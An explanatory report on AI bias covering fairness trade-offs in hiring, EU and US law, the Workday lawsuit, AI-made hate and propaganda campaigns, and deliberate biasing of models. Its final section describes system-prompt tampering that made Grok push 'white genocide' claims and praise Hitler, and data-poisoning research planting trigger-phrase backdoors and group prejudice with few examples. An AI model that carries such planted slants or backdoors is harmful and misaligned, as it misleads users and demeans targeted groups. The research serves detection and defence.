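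Even with a warning, people who had the AI's help made more errors than people who worked alone. The task involved coloured cells, so it doesn't show how readily people would pick up a prejudice against a group. It was also easy enough for the participants to do well without help. In hiring, the right answer is less obvious, and recruiters may never learn how rejected candidates would have performed, so they have fewer chances to notice that the advice was wrong.

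## What should a corrected model do, and what does the law ask of it?

Before developers correct a model, they have to decide what a fair result would be. People disagree about that, and a model often can't satisfy all of their standards at once.

### When standards of fairness conflict

Suppose an employer requires a score of 60 on a skills test, and 100 people from each of two groups apply. Sixty people in group A and 40 in group B meet the requirement.

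| Cut-off score (invented figures) | Group A applicants who reach it | Group B applicants who reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 70 | 50 | 30 |

If the employer accepts everyone who scores at least 60, it treats all applicants identically but accepts 60 per cent of group A and only 40 per cent of group B. To accept half of each group, it would need a cut-off of 70 for group A and 50 for group B. It would then reject ten people in group A who scored at least 60 and accept ten in group B who scored less than 60.

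The standards can conflict even if the employer accepts only qualified people. Suppose it has 60 places and gives 30 to each group. A qualified applicant then has a 50 per cent chance in group A (30 places for 60 people) and a 75 per cent chance in group B (30 places for 40 people). In general:

chance that a qualified applicant is accepted = s × p / q

Here s is the share of the group that the employer accepts, p is the share of accepted applicants who are qualified, and q is the share of the whole group that is qualified. If s and p are the same for both groups but q differs, a qualified applicant's chance of being accepted has to differ between the groups too. A more accurate model can't remove this conflict, because it follows from the arithmetic.

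Sometimes the requirement itself is at fault. If the test measures something the job doesn't need, the employer could replace it with one that predicts job performance just as well and produces a smaller gap between the groups' scores. But if the groups do differ in a skill the job needs, the employer has to choose between the standards.

Image models raise the same problem. In the earlier invented example, 100 pictures of software developers would include 20 women to match the workforce, or 50 to show men and women equally. A request for a picture of the US Congress of 1789 should produce only men.

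### The case for each standard

The case for identical treatment is strongest in decisions about individuals, because an applicant isn't responsible for their group's average score. Identical treatment is also easy to check with a paired audit. However, it passes on any unfairness that affected people before they applied. If group B's members went to worse schools, a single cut-off means fewer of them get jobs. Lowering the cut-off for everyone in group B is a crude remedy, since it also helps members who went to good schools and does nothing for people in group A who went to bad ones.

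Equal representation is easier to defend in pictures than in hiring, because nobody loses a job when a model generates more pictures of women at computers. Its supporters argue that pictures influence which jobs people think are open to them. But it also makes pictures less accurate when men and women aren't equally represented in a job. Someone illustrating an article about the shortage of women in software, for example, would get pictures that hide the shortage.

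In other cases, a model errs by ignoring a difference. If it tells everyone who asks how to recognise a skin infection to look for redness, the advice is less useful to people with dark skin, on which redness is harder to see. American disability law addresses a similar problem by requiring employers to make reasonable accommodations. For example, an applicant who uses a screen reader may need more time for a written test, because under the usual time limit the test would partly measure the disability.

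A model that adapts its answers to users can also stereotype them. If a user mentions having dark skin, the model has a good reason to change its advice about redness, but a user's name is a much weaker reason to change it. A simple paired audit would count both changes as bias. Testers therefore also need questions whose right answer differs between groups, or they will reward a model for ignoring differences that matter.

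### When a correction goes too far

Overcorrection happens when a fix for one bias produces an error or a bias in the other direction. Sometimes developers apply a reasonable correction where it doesn't belong, as when Gemini drew Black Nazi soldiers. A correction can also be too strong, which may be why most of the newer models in the hiring audit favoured women.

Whether a correction is too strong depends on the standard used to judge it, as with the pictures of software developers. Requests for historical scenes are easier to judge because records usually show who was there.

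Gao and colleagues argue that a hiring model that favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. Identical résumés may not show identical ability if one applicant overcame more obstacles to earn the same grades, but a name is poor evidence of what a particular person has overcome. An employer that wants to take obstacles into account could ask about them directly.

### Political even-handedness

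People also want models to treat groups with different political views fairly. Developers mostly test for this by comparing a model's replies to opposing requests. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt might ask for an argument in favour of the Democratic Party's health policy and the other for one in favour of the Republican Party's. A second model judges whether the two replies are equally thorough and helpful. The test separately records how often the tested model acknowledges opposing arguments and how often it refuses to answer.

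Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent for even-handedness, GPT-5 scored 89 per cent and Llama 4 scored 66 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all three. Anthropic, which makes Claude, designed the test and used one of its own models as the judge, so the ranking would be more convincing if an independent group reproduced it.

OpenAI had published a different test a month earlier. It used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from neutral to strongly partisan. OpenAI checked the answers for five faults, including presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side and inflaming the user's view. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotionally charged ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's replies to real users showed signs of political bias, but the figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics.

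Critics object that there is no neutral point from which to measure a slant. A position on public health care that counts as moderate in Britain may count as left-wing in the United States, and in a country with six parties no view has a single opposite. Even-handedness can also mislead when a dispute is about facts, as it would if a model argued equally well for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism.

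The objection is partly right. Somebody has to choose the topics and the pairs, and decide when the evidence settles a question, so a perfect score can't prove that a model is neutral. But a model that writes a speech for one party's candidate and refuses to write one for the other's has a double standard, and a tester can see this without knowing where the political centre is.

### What European law requires

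The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment software as "high-risk". Providers of this software will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and correct them. These duties start on 2 December 2027 under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The previous start date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026).

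Even then, the duties won't cover every product. A system already on the market before December 2027 has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company could release recruitment software in November 2027 and avoid the duties as long as it didn't significantly change the design. Europe's older discrimination laws apply to employers in the meantime, whether or not they use AI.

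The amended Act already allows companies to use sensitive personal data to look for bias. European data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other characteristics, but a company that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity can't easily compare results between ethnic groups. Van Bekkum's *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2024) examined this clash between discrimination law and data protection law in an earlier version of the Act, which made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends the exception to other providers and to organisations that use AI systems.

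The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits re-use of the data and protects people's identities, for example by replacing their names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the company documents their access.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
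- Its records explain why it needed the data.

A paired audit with invented names doesn't need data from real applicants, so the first condition may rule out using sensitive data for that kind of test. The exception is most useful for finding harmful rules that a model applies to everyone, such as a preference for continuous service, because finding them requires results for real applicants. The condition on other parties could make it hard to give the data to an outside auditor.

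For providers and users covered by the extension, using the data is optional because the article does not require them to test. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) still treats the wider permission as a problem. Gender and age are not on the list of specially protected data, so companies can test for gender and age bias under the ordinary data protection rules.

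### American discrimination law

American federal law prohibits two kinds of discrimination in hiring. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the job requires the rule. Even then, an employer can lose the case if it refuses to adopt an equally good alternative that disadvantages the group less.

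These rules limit what an employer could do in the example of the two groups, if the groups differ by race or sex:

| Employer's choice | Acceptance rates | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 60 for everyone | 60% and 40% | Disparate impact, unless the job requires that score |
| Cut-offs of 70 and 50 | 50% and 50% | Disparate treatment |
| A different test that suits the job as well and separates the groups less | Closer together | Lowest of the three |

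Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, an acceptance rate below four-fifths of the highest group's is a sign of disparate impact. Here the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67. The employer can't fix it by using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes, because Congress expressly banned that in 1991. A model that favours Black applicants or women could also expose the employer to claims, since the US Supreme Court ruled in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than members of minority groups.

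An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. It didn't change the statutes, and applicants can still sue.

### The Workday case

The most prominent such lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after companies that used the software rejected him more than 100 times, often within minutes of his applying (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

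On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the proposed class claims against Workday, so the company must answer them. She allowed claims under California law from people who live and applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its Californian headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. She did not decide whether Workday had discriminated or whether the applicants can sue as a class.

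Workday denies wrongdoing and said in a statement that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". If that is true, it is a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but it doesn't answer a claim of disparate impact, because a gap in employment can count as a qualification and still put disabled people at a disadvantage.

The dispute over group claims is still open. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November, one opposing class certification and the other asking the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. Workday argues that employers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these applicants. It also says applicants reported the same results from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed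 feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. These are one side's arguments, and the judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. When software doesn't record a characteristic, it is harder to show whether the software harms a group, even though the omission may make the software look fairer.

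### City and state rules

New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, which would give 0.67 in the example. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool. It also covers only race, ethnicity and sex, which leaves out the age and disability claims in the Workday case.

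Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but enforcement has been weak. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had checked 32 companies and found one failure to comply. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible failures among the same companies.

Several states regulate the results of automated hiring more directly. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring and allow employers to cite their anti-bias testing in their defence. Mills reports that since October 2026, Connecticut employers have been unable to defend themselves against discrimination claims by blaming AI.

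Colorado went further in 2024 with a law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to take measures against discrimination, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the federal government joined the case two weeks later. On 27 April a court blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and in May the state replaced the law. The new version drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, 2026, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*). It mainly requires notice, documentation and rights for the people affected when automated tools influence important decisions.

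The new law also voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of such tools (Holland & Knight, 2026). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was suspended because of the xAI case.

### Federal demands for neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order that covers language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be "truth-seeking", which includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that developers should not build in. A developer may still include an ideological judgement if the user asks for it or can readily see it.

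In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts, ask suppliers for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions, and give users a way to report problems. The rules apply only to government purchases, but a company that sells the same model to everyone might change it for all its customers.

A second order, from December 2025, targets state AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so this one directs federal agencies to challenge such laws. It required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC published its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July. Under the proposal,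 a company that steers a model away from what consumers reasonably expect may be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with state law. Clear disclosure might avoid the problem. The proposal isn't legally binding, and the FTC took comments on it until 31 July.

The campaign group EPIC (2026) replies that obeying a consumer protection law isn't deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to override state laws. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the judge of what is true. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the proposal is wrong about both how developers build models and what "accurate" means. Developers shape a model's answers at every stage of training, so there is no unsteered output to compare with the corrected one.

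### Where the demands pull apart

The sharpest legal conflict is over disparate impact. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's original law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The example of the two groups shows why the first objection has some merit. If a company must equalise acceptance rates and the groups' scores differ, the quickest way to do so is to treat people differently by race or sex.

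But a company can also reduce disparate impact without considering anyone's group in its decisions. It could drop a requirement that the job doesn't need, or stop penalising career breaks. The Justice Department's argument is therefore stronger against the diversity exemption and any demand for equal results than against a duty to look for unnecessary barriers.

Accuracy can conflict with discrimination law as well. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict which applicants employers will hire, using records from companies that preferred men. The most accurate model would also favour men, and an employer that used it could break the law. Correcting the model would make it worse at predicting those companies' decisions, but might make it better at predicting who would do the job well. Whether the correction makes the model less accurate depends on whether the customer thought it was buying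 predictions of hiring decisions or of job performance.

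## How is generative AI used to mass-produce prejudiced and slanted content?

People spread prejudice and propaganda through cartoons, forged letters and paid commenters long before generative AI existed. Generative AI reduces the money, skill and time this work takes, but it does much less to help anyone find an audience.

### What the tools change

People who can't draw, compose music or edit video can now make images, songs and videos by typing a request. CyberWell is an Israeli nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online. Its head, Tal-Or Cohen Montemayor, says in Ynetnews' *Report warns of surge in AI-generated Holocaust denial ahead of Yom HaShoah* that work that once needed coordination and technical skill is now instant. Speed matters because hateful material spreads well while an event is in the news. During the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a song celebrating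 violence against Jews circulated on all the major platforms. Its maker used Suno, an AI song generator, according to PPC Land's *AI-generated antisemitism hit 30 million views as platforms fall behind* (2026).

Translation has improved too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed research institute whose website called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called that government the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so the phrase probably came from a crude machine translation. The people promoting the institute used ChatGPT for their English social media posts and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian.

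A model can also write one message in many ways and attribute each version to a different speaker. Readers may then think that several people reached the same opinion independently. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed Iranian operators who had invented seven journalists. Other propagandists have attributed their scripts to real people.

Realism helps with some kinds of deception. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that a Russian operation spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. But much hateful material isn't meant to look real. Researchers have found cartoons of Muslims as snakes in skullcaps and trailers for imaginary children's films that mock the Holocaust. The cheerful style can make the message look like a joke and help it reach younger viewers.

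### What a picture costs

According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India*, published in September 2025, a ChatGPT subscription in India could cost less than $5 a month. Suppose that a subscriber makes 600 pictures a month and spends a minute on each, that an illustrator would need half an hour for each, and that the wage is $10 an hour. All of these figures except the subscription price are hypothetical, and the plan might not allow so many pictures.

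| Method | Subscription | Labour | Total for 600 pictures | Cost per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $5 | $100 | $105 | 17.5 cents |
| Illustrator | – | $3,000 | $3,000 | $5 |

The AI pictures cost less than a twentieth as much, and nearly all of that cost is the subscriber's time. An unpaid enthusiast would pay less than a cent per picture.

The saving probably matters less to a government or a well-funded campaign than to a lone bigot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user who worked on behalf of Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The user prepared pitches for covert campaigns in Africa, and the most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. A hundred $5 subscriptions would cost $6,000 a year, or 1 per cent of that. One of the pitches included a network of local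 agents and large public events, and AI doesn't make those much cheaper.

Money and staff still matter because propaganda has to reach an audience. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* (2024) that AI had increased the volume of propaganda and improved its translation, but propagandists still struggled to get it in front of people in a believable way.

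In the Rybar case, the user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in one request, and six of them appeared on six different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and another got 57 views on an account with 827. This is a rough test, because there were only six tweets and their wording differed, but OpenAI's conclusion that the size of the following mattered more than the use of AI seems sound.

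### Which tools people use

Many documented cases involve consumer products. CyberWell found antisemitic material that people had made with two video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, and with Suno and X's chatbot Grok. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate names the image generators Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E. OpenAI, Google and Suno restrict hate speech, but a safeguard that looks for slurs or threats can miss a request for a demeaning cartoon that contains neither.

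Other people avoid such safeguards by running open-weight models on their own computers. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concludes that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, but OpenAI could not tell which tools produced the posts about Takaichi.

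People can also build a chatbot that expresses hateful views, either by writing a system prompt that gives it a bigoted character or by retraining an open-weight model. Unlike a post with fixed wording, the chatbot can answer each visitor's objections for as long as the visitor keeps talking.

### Hatred of Jews and Muslims

Hateful material attacks a group, while political propaganda promotes a slanted account of an event or policy and may not mention any group. Two monitoring organisations have published detailed collections of hateful material.

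CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) examines 307 AI-generated posts that analysts checked and judged antisemitic. The analysts collected the posts from TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and X between January 2025 and February 2026. All were in English, according to Oliver's *AI-generated antisemitism is exploding online* (2026). About a third depicted Jews as greedy or obsessed with money, a prejudice that also appeared, in milder form, in the StereoTales stories. A fifth concerned the Holocaust, and another fifth reacted to news events with violent rhetoric.

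CyberWell used the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism. Critics object to some of the definition's examples because they concern criticism of Israel. The dispute has little effect on this collection, since 75.6 per cent of the posts matched the example about stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which isn't contested.

The 307 posts in CyberWell's collection had 30.3 million views, an average of about 99,000 each. The average is a poor guide to a typical post because the song from the war with Iran and its variants account for much of the collection's engagement. The total also leaves out a lot of content. PPC Land reports that nearly 60,000 TikTok videos used an AI-generated audio clip about a 9/11 conspiracy theory, and that the first 50 alone had over 50 million views, more than all 307 posts combined.

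Only about five of the posts date from before June 2025, and CyberWell regards that month as a sharp turning point in the amount of such material. The war with Iran began that month, but better video generators also came out in 2025, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. The collection also reflects when and where analysts searched.

The same caution applies to CyberWell's finding that violent material was more than twice as common among AI-generated posts as in its general collection of antisemitic posts from 2025. The two collections draw on different mixes of platforms. X supplied 8 per cent of the AI-generated posts and 37 per cent of the general collection. If violent posts are more common on video platforms than on X, that would explain part of the difference. A comparison within a single platform would be more convincing.

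In India, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate selected 297 public accounts on X, Facebook and Instagram that had large followings and a record of posting hateful material. Among their Hindi and English posts from May 2023 to May 2025, it found 1,326 that used AI-generated pictures or videos to attack Muslims. The posts sexualized Muslim women, compared Muslims with animals, made violence look attractive or promoted conspiracy theories. They peaked in September 2024, partly because of a conspiracy theory that accused Muslims of sabotaging the railways, and again in March 2025, when social media users were remaking pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli.

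Few such posts appeared before mid-2024, and many appeared afterwards. This is fairly good evidence that established propagandists adopted AI once image generators became easy to use. It doesn't show how common the material is in India, because the researchers chose accounts where they expected to find it.

The posts' "total engagement" of 27.3 million also needs careful interpretation, because about 90 per cent of it is views, and nearly all the recorded views come from X.

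| Platform | Posts | Total engagement | Likes, comments and shares only |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 509 | 24.9 million | 0.77 million |
| Instagram | 462 | 2.32 million | 1.87 million |
| Facebook | 355 | 0.15 million | 0.14 million |

X had more than ten times as much total engagement as Instagram, but Instagram posts averaged about 4,000 likes, comments and shares, compared with 1,500 on X. The center reports that sexualized pictures of Muslim women received 6.7 million "interactions", the most of any category. That figure must include views, because likes, comments and shares across all categories total only 2.8 million. A category that appeared more often on X would therefore have an advantage in the ranking.

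### Slanted politics and stolen faces

Propaganda often works by making an opinion look more popular than it is. Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) describes many AI-generated TikTok videos of protests in European countries. Experts said the videos were meant to deepen divisions in society. A video of an imaginary crowd can do this without any hateful words, and seeing so many apparent allies may encourage people who sympathise with the cause.

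In *Stolen Faces*, Steel and colleagues (2026) investigated a network that targets Canadians with videos about their country's trade war with the United States. Its operators take videos of real content creators, add an AI-generated voice and redraw the lips to match. In one case, they copied a 21-second clip from an American woman's video about dating and looped it forwards and backwards for 200 seconds. In the new version, she appeared to talk about tariffs, job losses and Alberta's referendum.

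The researchers traced the network through features its videos shared, including titles, captions and typing errors. They found 257 accounts on TikTok and 36 on Instagram. The total of 293 is a minimum, because this method misses accounts whose videos lack those features. Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which had 22.1 million plays. Over that period, output rose from two videos a day, posted by three accounts, to 108 a day, posted by 157 accounts.

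The videos averaged about 6,900 plays each, but one story, about a "48-hour ultimatum" from President Trump that never happened, had 5.1 million plays, nearly a quarter of the total. The operators' political aim is unclear. They used a single clip of one man for six videos. In one he says that Canada's economy is collapsing, and in another he says that Canada is building a future beyond the United States. Posting times and account settings suggest that the operators work in East or Southeast Asia, but the researchers don't know who they are.

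### Where hatred, politics and money overlap

Propaganda against a government can include hatred of a group. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two networks that probably operated from China. One criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and its operators requested comments and cartoons in bulk, including comments claiming that "Jewish capital" manipulates public opinion. Political parties have also used such material openly. In April 2025, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, Italian opposition parties complained that Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini's League had distributed AI-generated pictures of dark-skinned men attacking women and police officers.

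People who make propaganda don't necessarily believe it. In June 2026, Steel's organisation, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, reported on 340 Facebook pages that made money from AI-generated fake news aimed at Canadians. But the face-stealing network had no visible source of income.

Some operators work for paying clients. In the June report, OpenAI traced one of the two networks to what was probably a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that resembled the work of a marketing company. An operator's motive affects which remedies are likely to work. Cutting off advertising income could shut down a commercial fake-news page, but it would not affect a company paid by a government or a person who posts out of conviction.

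### How far covert campaigns spread

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed evidence on covert campaigns, because its investigators can read what the operators typed into ChatGPT and then search the internet for matching posts. They rate each campaign's spread from 1 to 6 on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale. A campaign in category 1 stays on one platform, while one in category 4 has reached the mainstream media. The ratings below come from OpenAI's reports of February, June and August 2026 and from its *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October.

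| Month | Campaign | Main use of ChatGPT | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Articles and comments | 4 (low end) |
| February | Pro-Russian articles for African news sites | Articles and posts | 4 (low end) |
| February | Posts for Rybar and other accounts | Posts and comments | 3 (top end) |
| June | Chinese network on US technology policy and tariffs | Comments and cartoons | 1 |
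| August | Russian promotion of a supposed research institute | Promotional posts | 3 (low end) |
| October | Russian campaign in Latin America | Reports to superiors | 5 |
| October | Iranian articles on the war with the United States | Articles and emails to editors | 4 |
| October | Comments by the same Iranian operators | Comments | 2 |

None of the five campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) scored above 2. The later scores are higher, but not clearly because AI improved. The campaigns that scored 4 or 5 got their stories into real news outlets, while those that relied on fake accounts mostly scored lower. OpenAI also chooses which campaigns to report, so they aren't a random sample from either year.

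The highest-rated campaign made little use of AI for its propaganda, and forgers could have carried it out before chatbots existed. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian operatives said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news report about one event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for people who express support for Bandera.

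Some of the other successes the operatives claimed may not be real. They mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and OpenAI warns that these reports took credit for events the operatives had nothing to do with, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

AI seems to have mattered more to the Iranian operation, which placed almost 100 articles by seven invented authors in small and medium-sized outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI-polished language made the articles seem authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled more a few years ago. But Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions on social media. A category 4 rating is based on where an article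 appeared, so a campaign can score well even if hardly anyone read its articles.

At the other extreme, the campaign against Takaichi had almost no visible audience. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had four views at most, and the most popular cartoon on the art site Pixiv had 108. OpenAI may have seen only part of the campaign, because the user reported that platforms had removed nearly 200 of its accounts within days.

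OpenAI can identify only the campaigns that use its products and that its investigators catch, so a careful operator with an open-weight model would not appear in these reports. The company also has a commercial interest in concluding that AI gives propagandists only modest help. The matching posts are public, though, and their low view counts don't depend on OpenAI's judgement.

### Views and persuasion

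Nobody can estimate from these collections how much prejudiced material people make with AI, or what share of online hatred it makes up. That would require a random sample of posts from each platform, a reliable way to identify the AI-generated ones and a count of hateful posts that people made by hand. The published totals can't be added together, because each group counted different things over a different period.

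View counts are also weak evidence of influence, because a platform may count the same person twice, or count someone who was disgusted or scrolled past. Experiments that measure people's opinions before and after exposure are better evidence of persuasion, and two from 2026 produced very different results.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion on 3,160 people. Whenever a particular economic policy came up in conversation, a chatbot argued against the user's view of it without revealing that this was its purpose. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

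*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) also found large effects from open persuasion. AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers did.

These results suggest that a chatbot that subtly slants its answers may do less damage than people fear, while one that argues openly for a hateful view could be more persuasive than a person doing the same. But neither experiment tested prejudice. Velez's team measured opinions about an economic policy, and feelings about a religious or ethnic group may be harder to change, or may change for reasons that have little to do with argument. Both studies also tested direct persuasion, whereas most of the documented material consists of pictures, songs and short videos, which can't respond to a viewer's doubts. Researchers would need to test whether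 seeing such material for weeks makes people more hostile to the group it attacks, and whether AI-generated versions do so more than handmade ones.

Hateful material can also do harm without changing anyone's mind. It can encourage people who already hate a group by making their view look normal. It can also frighten or humiliate members of the group, such as a Muslim woman who comes across sexualized pictures of Muslim women.

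## Can someone make a model biased on purpose?

People can spread prejudice with AI tools that work as their makers intended. They can also tamper with a model so that it gives slanted answers to other people's ordinary questions. They can do this through the operator's instructions, a retrained copy of the model, its original training data, or the web pages that a chatbot searches.

### Changing the instructions

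A company that runs a chatbot can add a slant to its system prompt in minutes, and so can an employee with access. The change costs almost nothing and affects every user at once.

On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, spent several hours bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. It did so even when a user asked about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said somebody had changed Grok's prompt without authorization early that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February.

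On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying model, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), xAI singled out three lines of instructions that told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said the update had made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including extremist ones.

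None of the three lines mentions Jews or any other group, so a search of the instructions for hateful content would have found nothing. If xAI's account is right, the change in May was deliberate, while the antisemitism in July was an accident caused by Grok copying bias in the prompt. But that account is the company's own, and Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thinks Grok's training probably also played a role.

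The main defences are to require a second person to approve every change and to publish the instructions. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish all of Grok's system prompts, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. Outsiders could therefore see that xAI had added a line in early July telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. That line was not one of the three that xAI later blamed, so published prompts may not reveal the cause of a problem.

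Both incidents were easy to notice because Grok posts in public and its replies were extreme. If a prompt made answers about one group only slightly less favourable, users would probably not notice. A tester could detect the change by running the same paired audit every week and comparing the results.

### Retraining a copy

Anyone with enough computing power can retrain an open-weight model, and it may take very few examples to introduce a slant. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) showed that 25 planted examples, or 0.25 per cent of the training set, could give a model a slant, which a second model then learned from the first. Most of the paper's experiments planted hidden advertising. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues retrained a Llama model to obey harmful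 requests that contained a trigger phrase. Success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the researchers increased the harmless ones from 1,000 to 100,000. A data supplier could therefore tamper with a company's model by slipping in a small number of bad examples.

*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) used harmless-looking text to plant a bias against a chosen group in three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the target was Muslims, the models' scores on the paper's measure of bias rose by 22 to 35 points, while their scores for other religious groups changed by 5 points or less. Earlier experiments had used unrelated text to pass on a liking for animals. This one shows that a prejudice can spread in a similar way, and reading the training examples might not reveal it.

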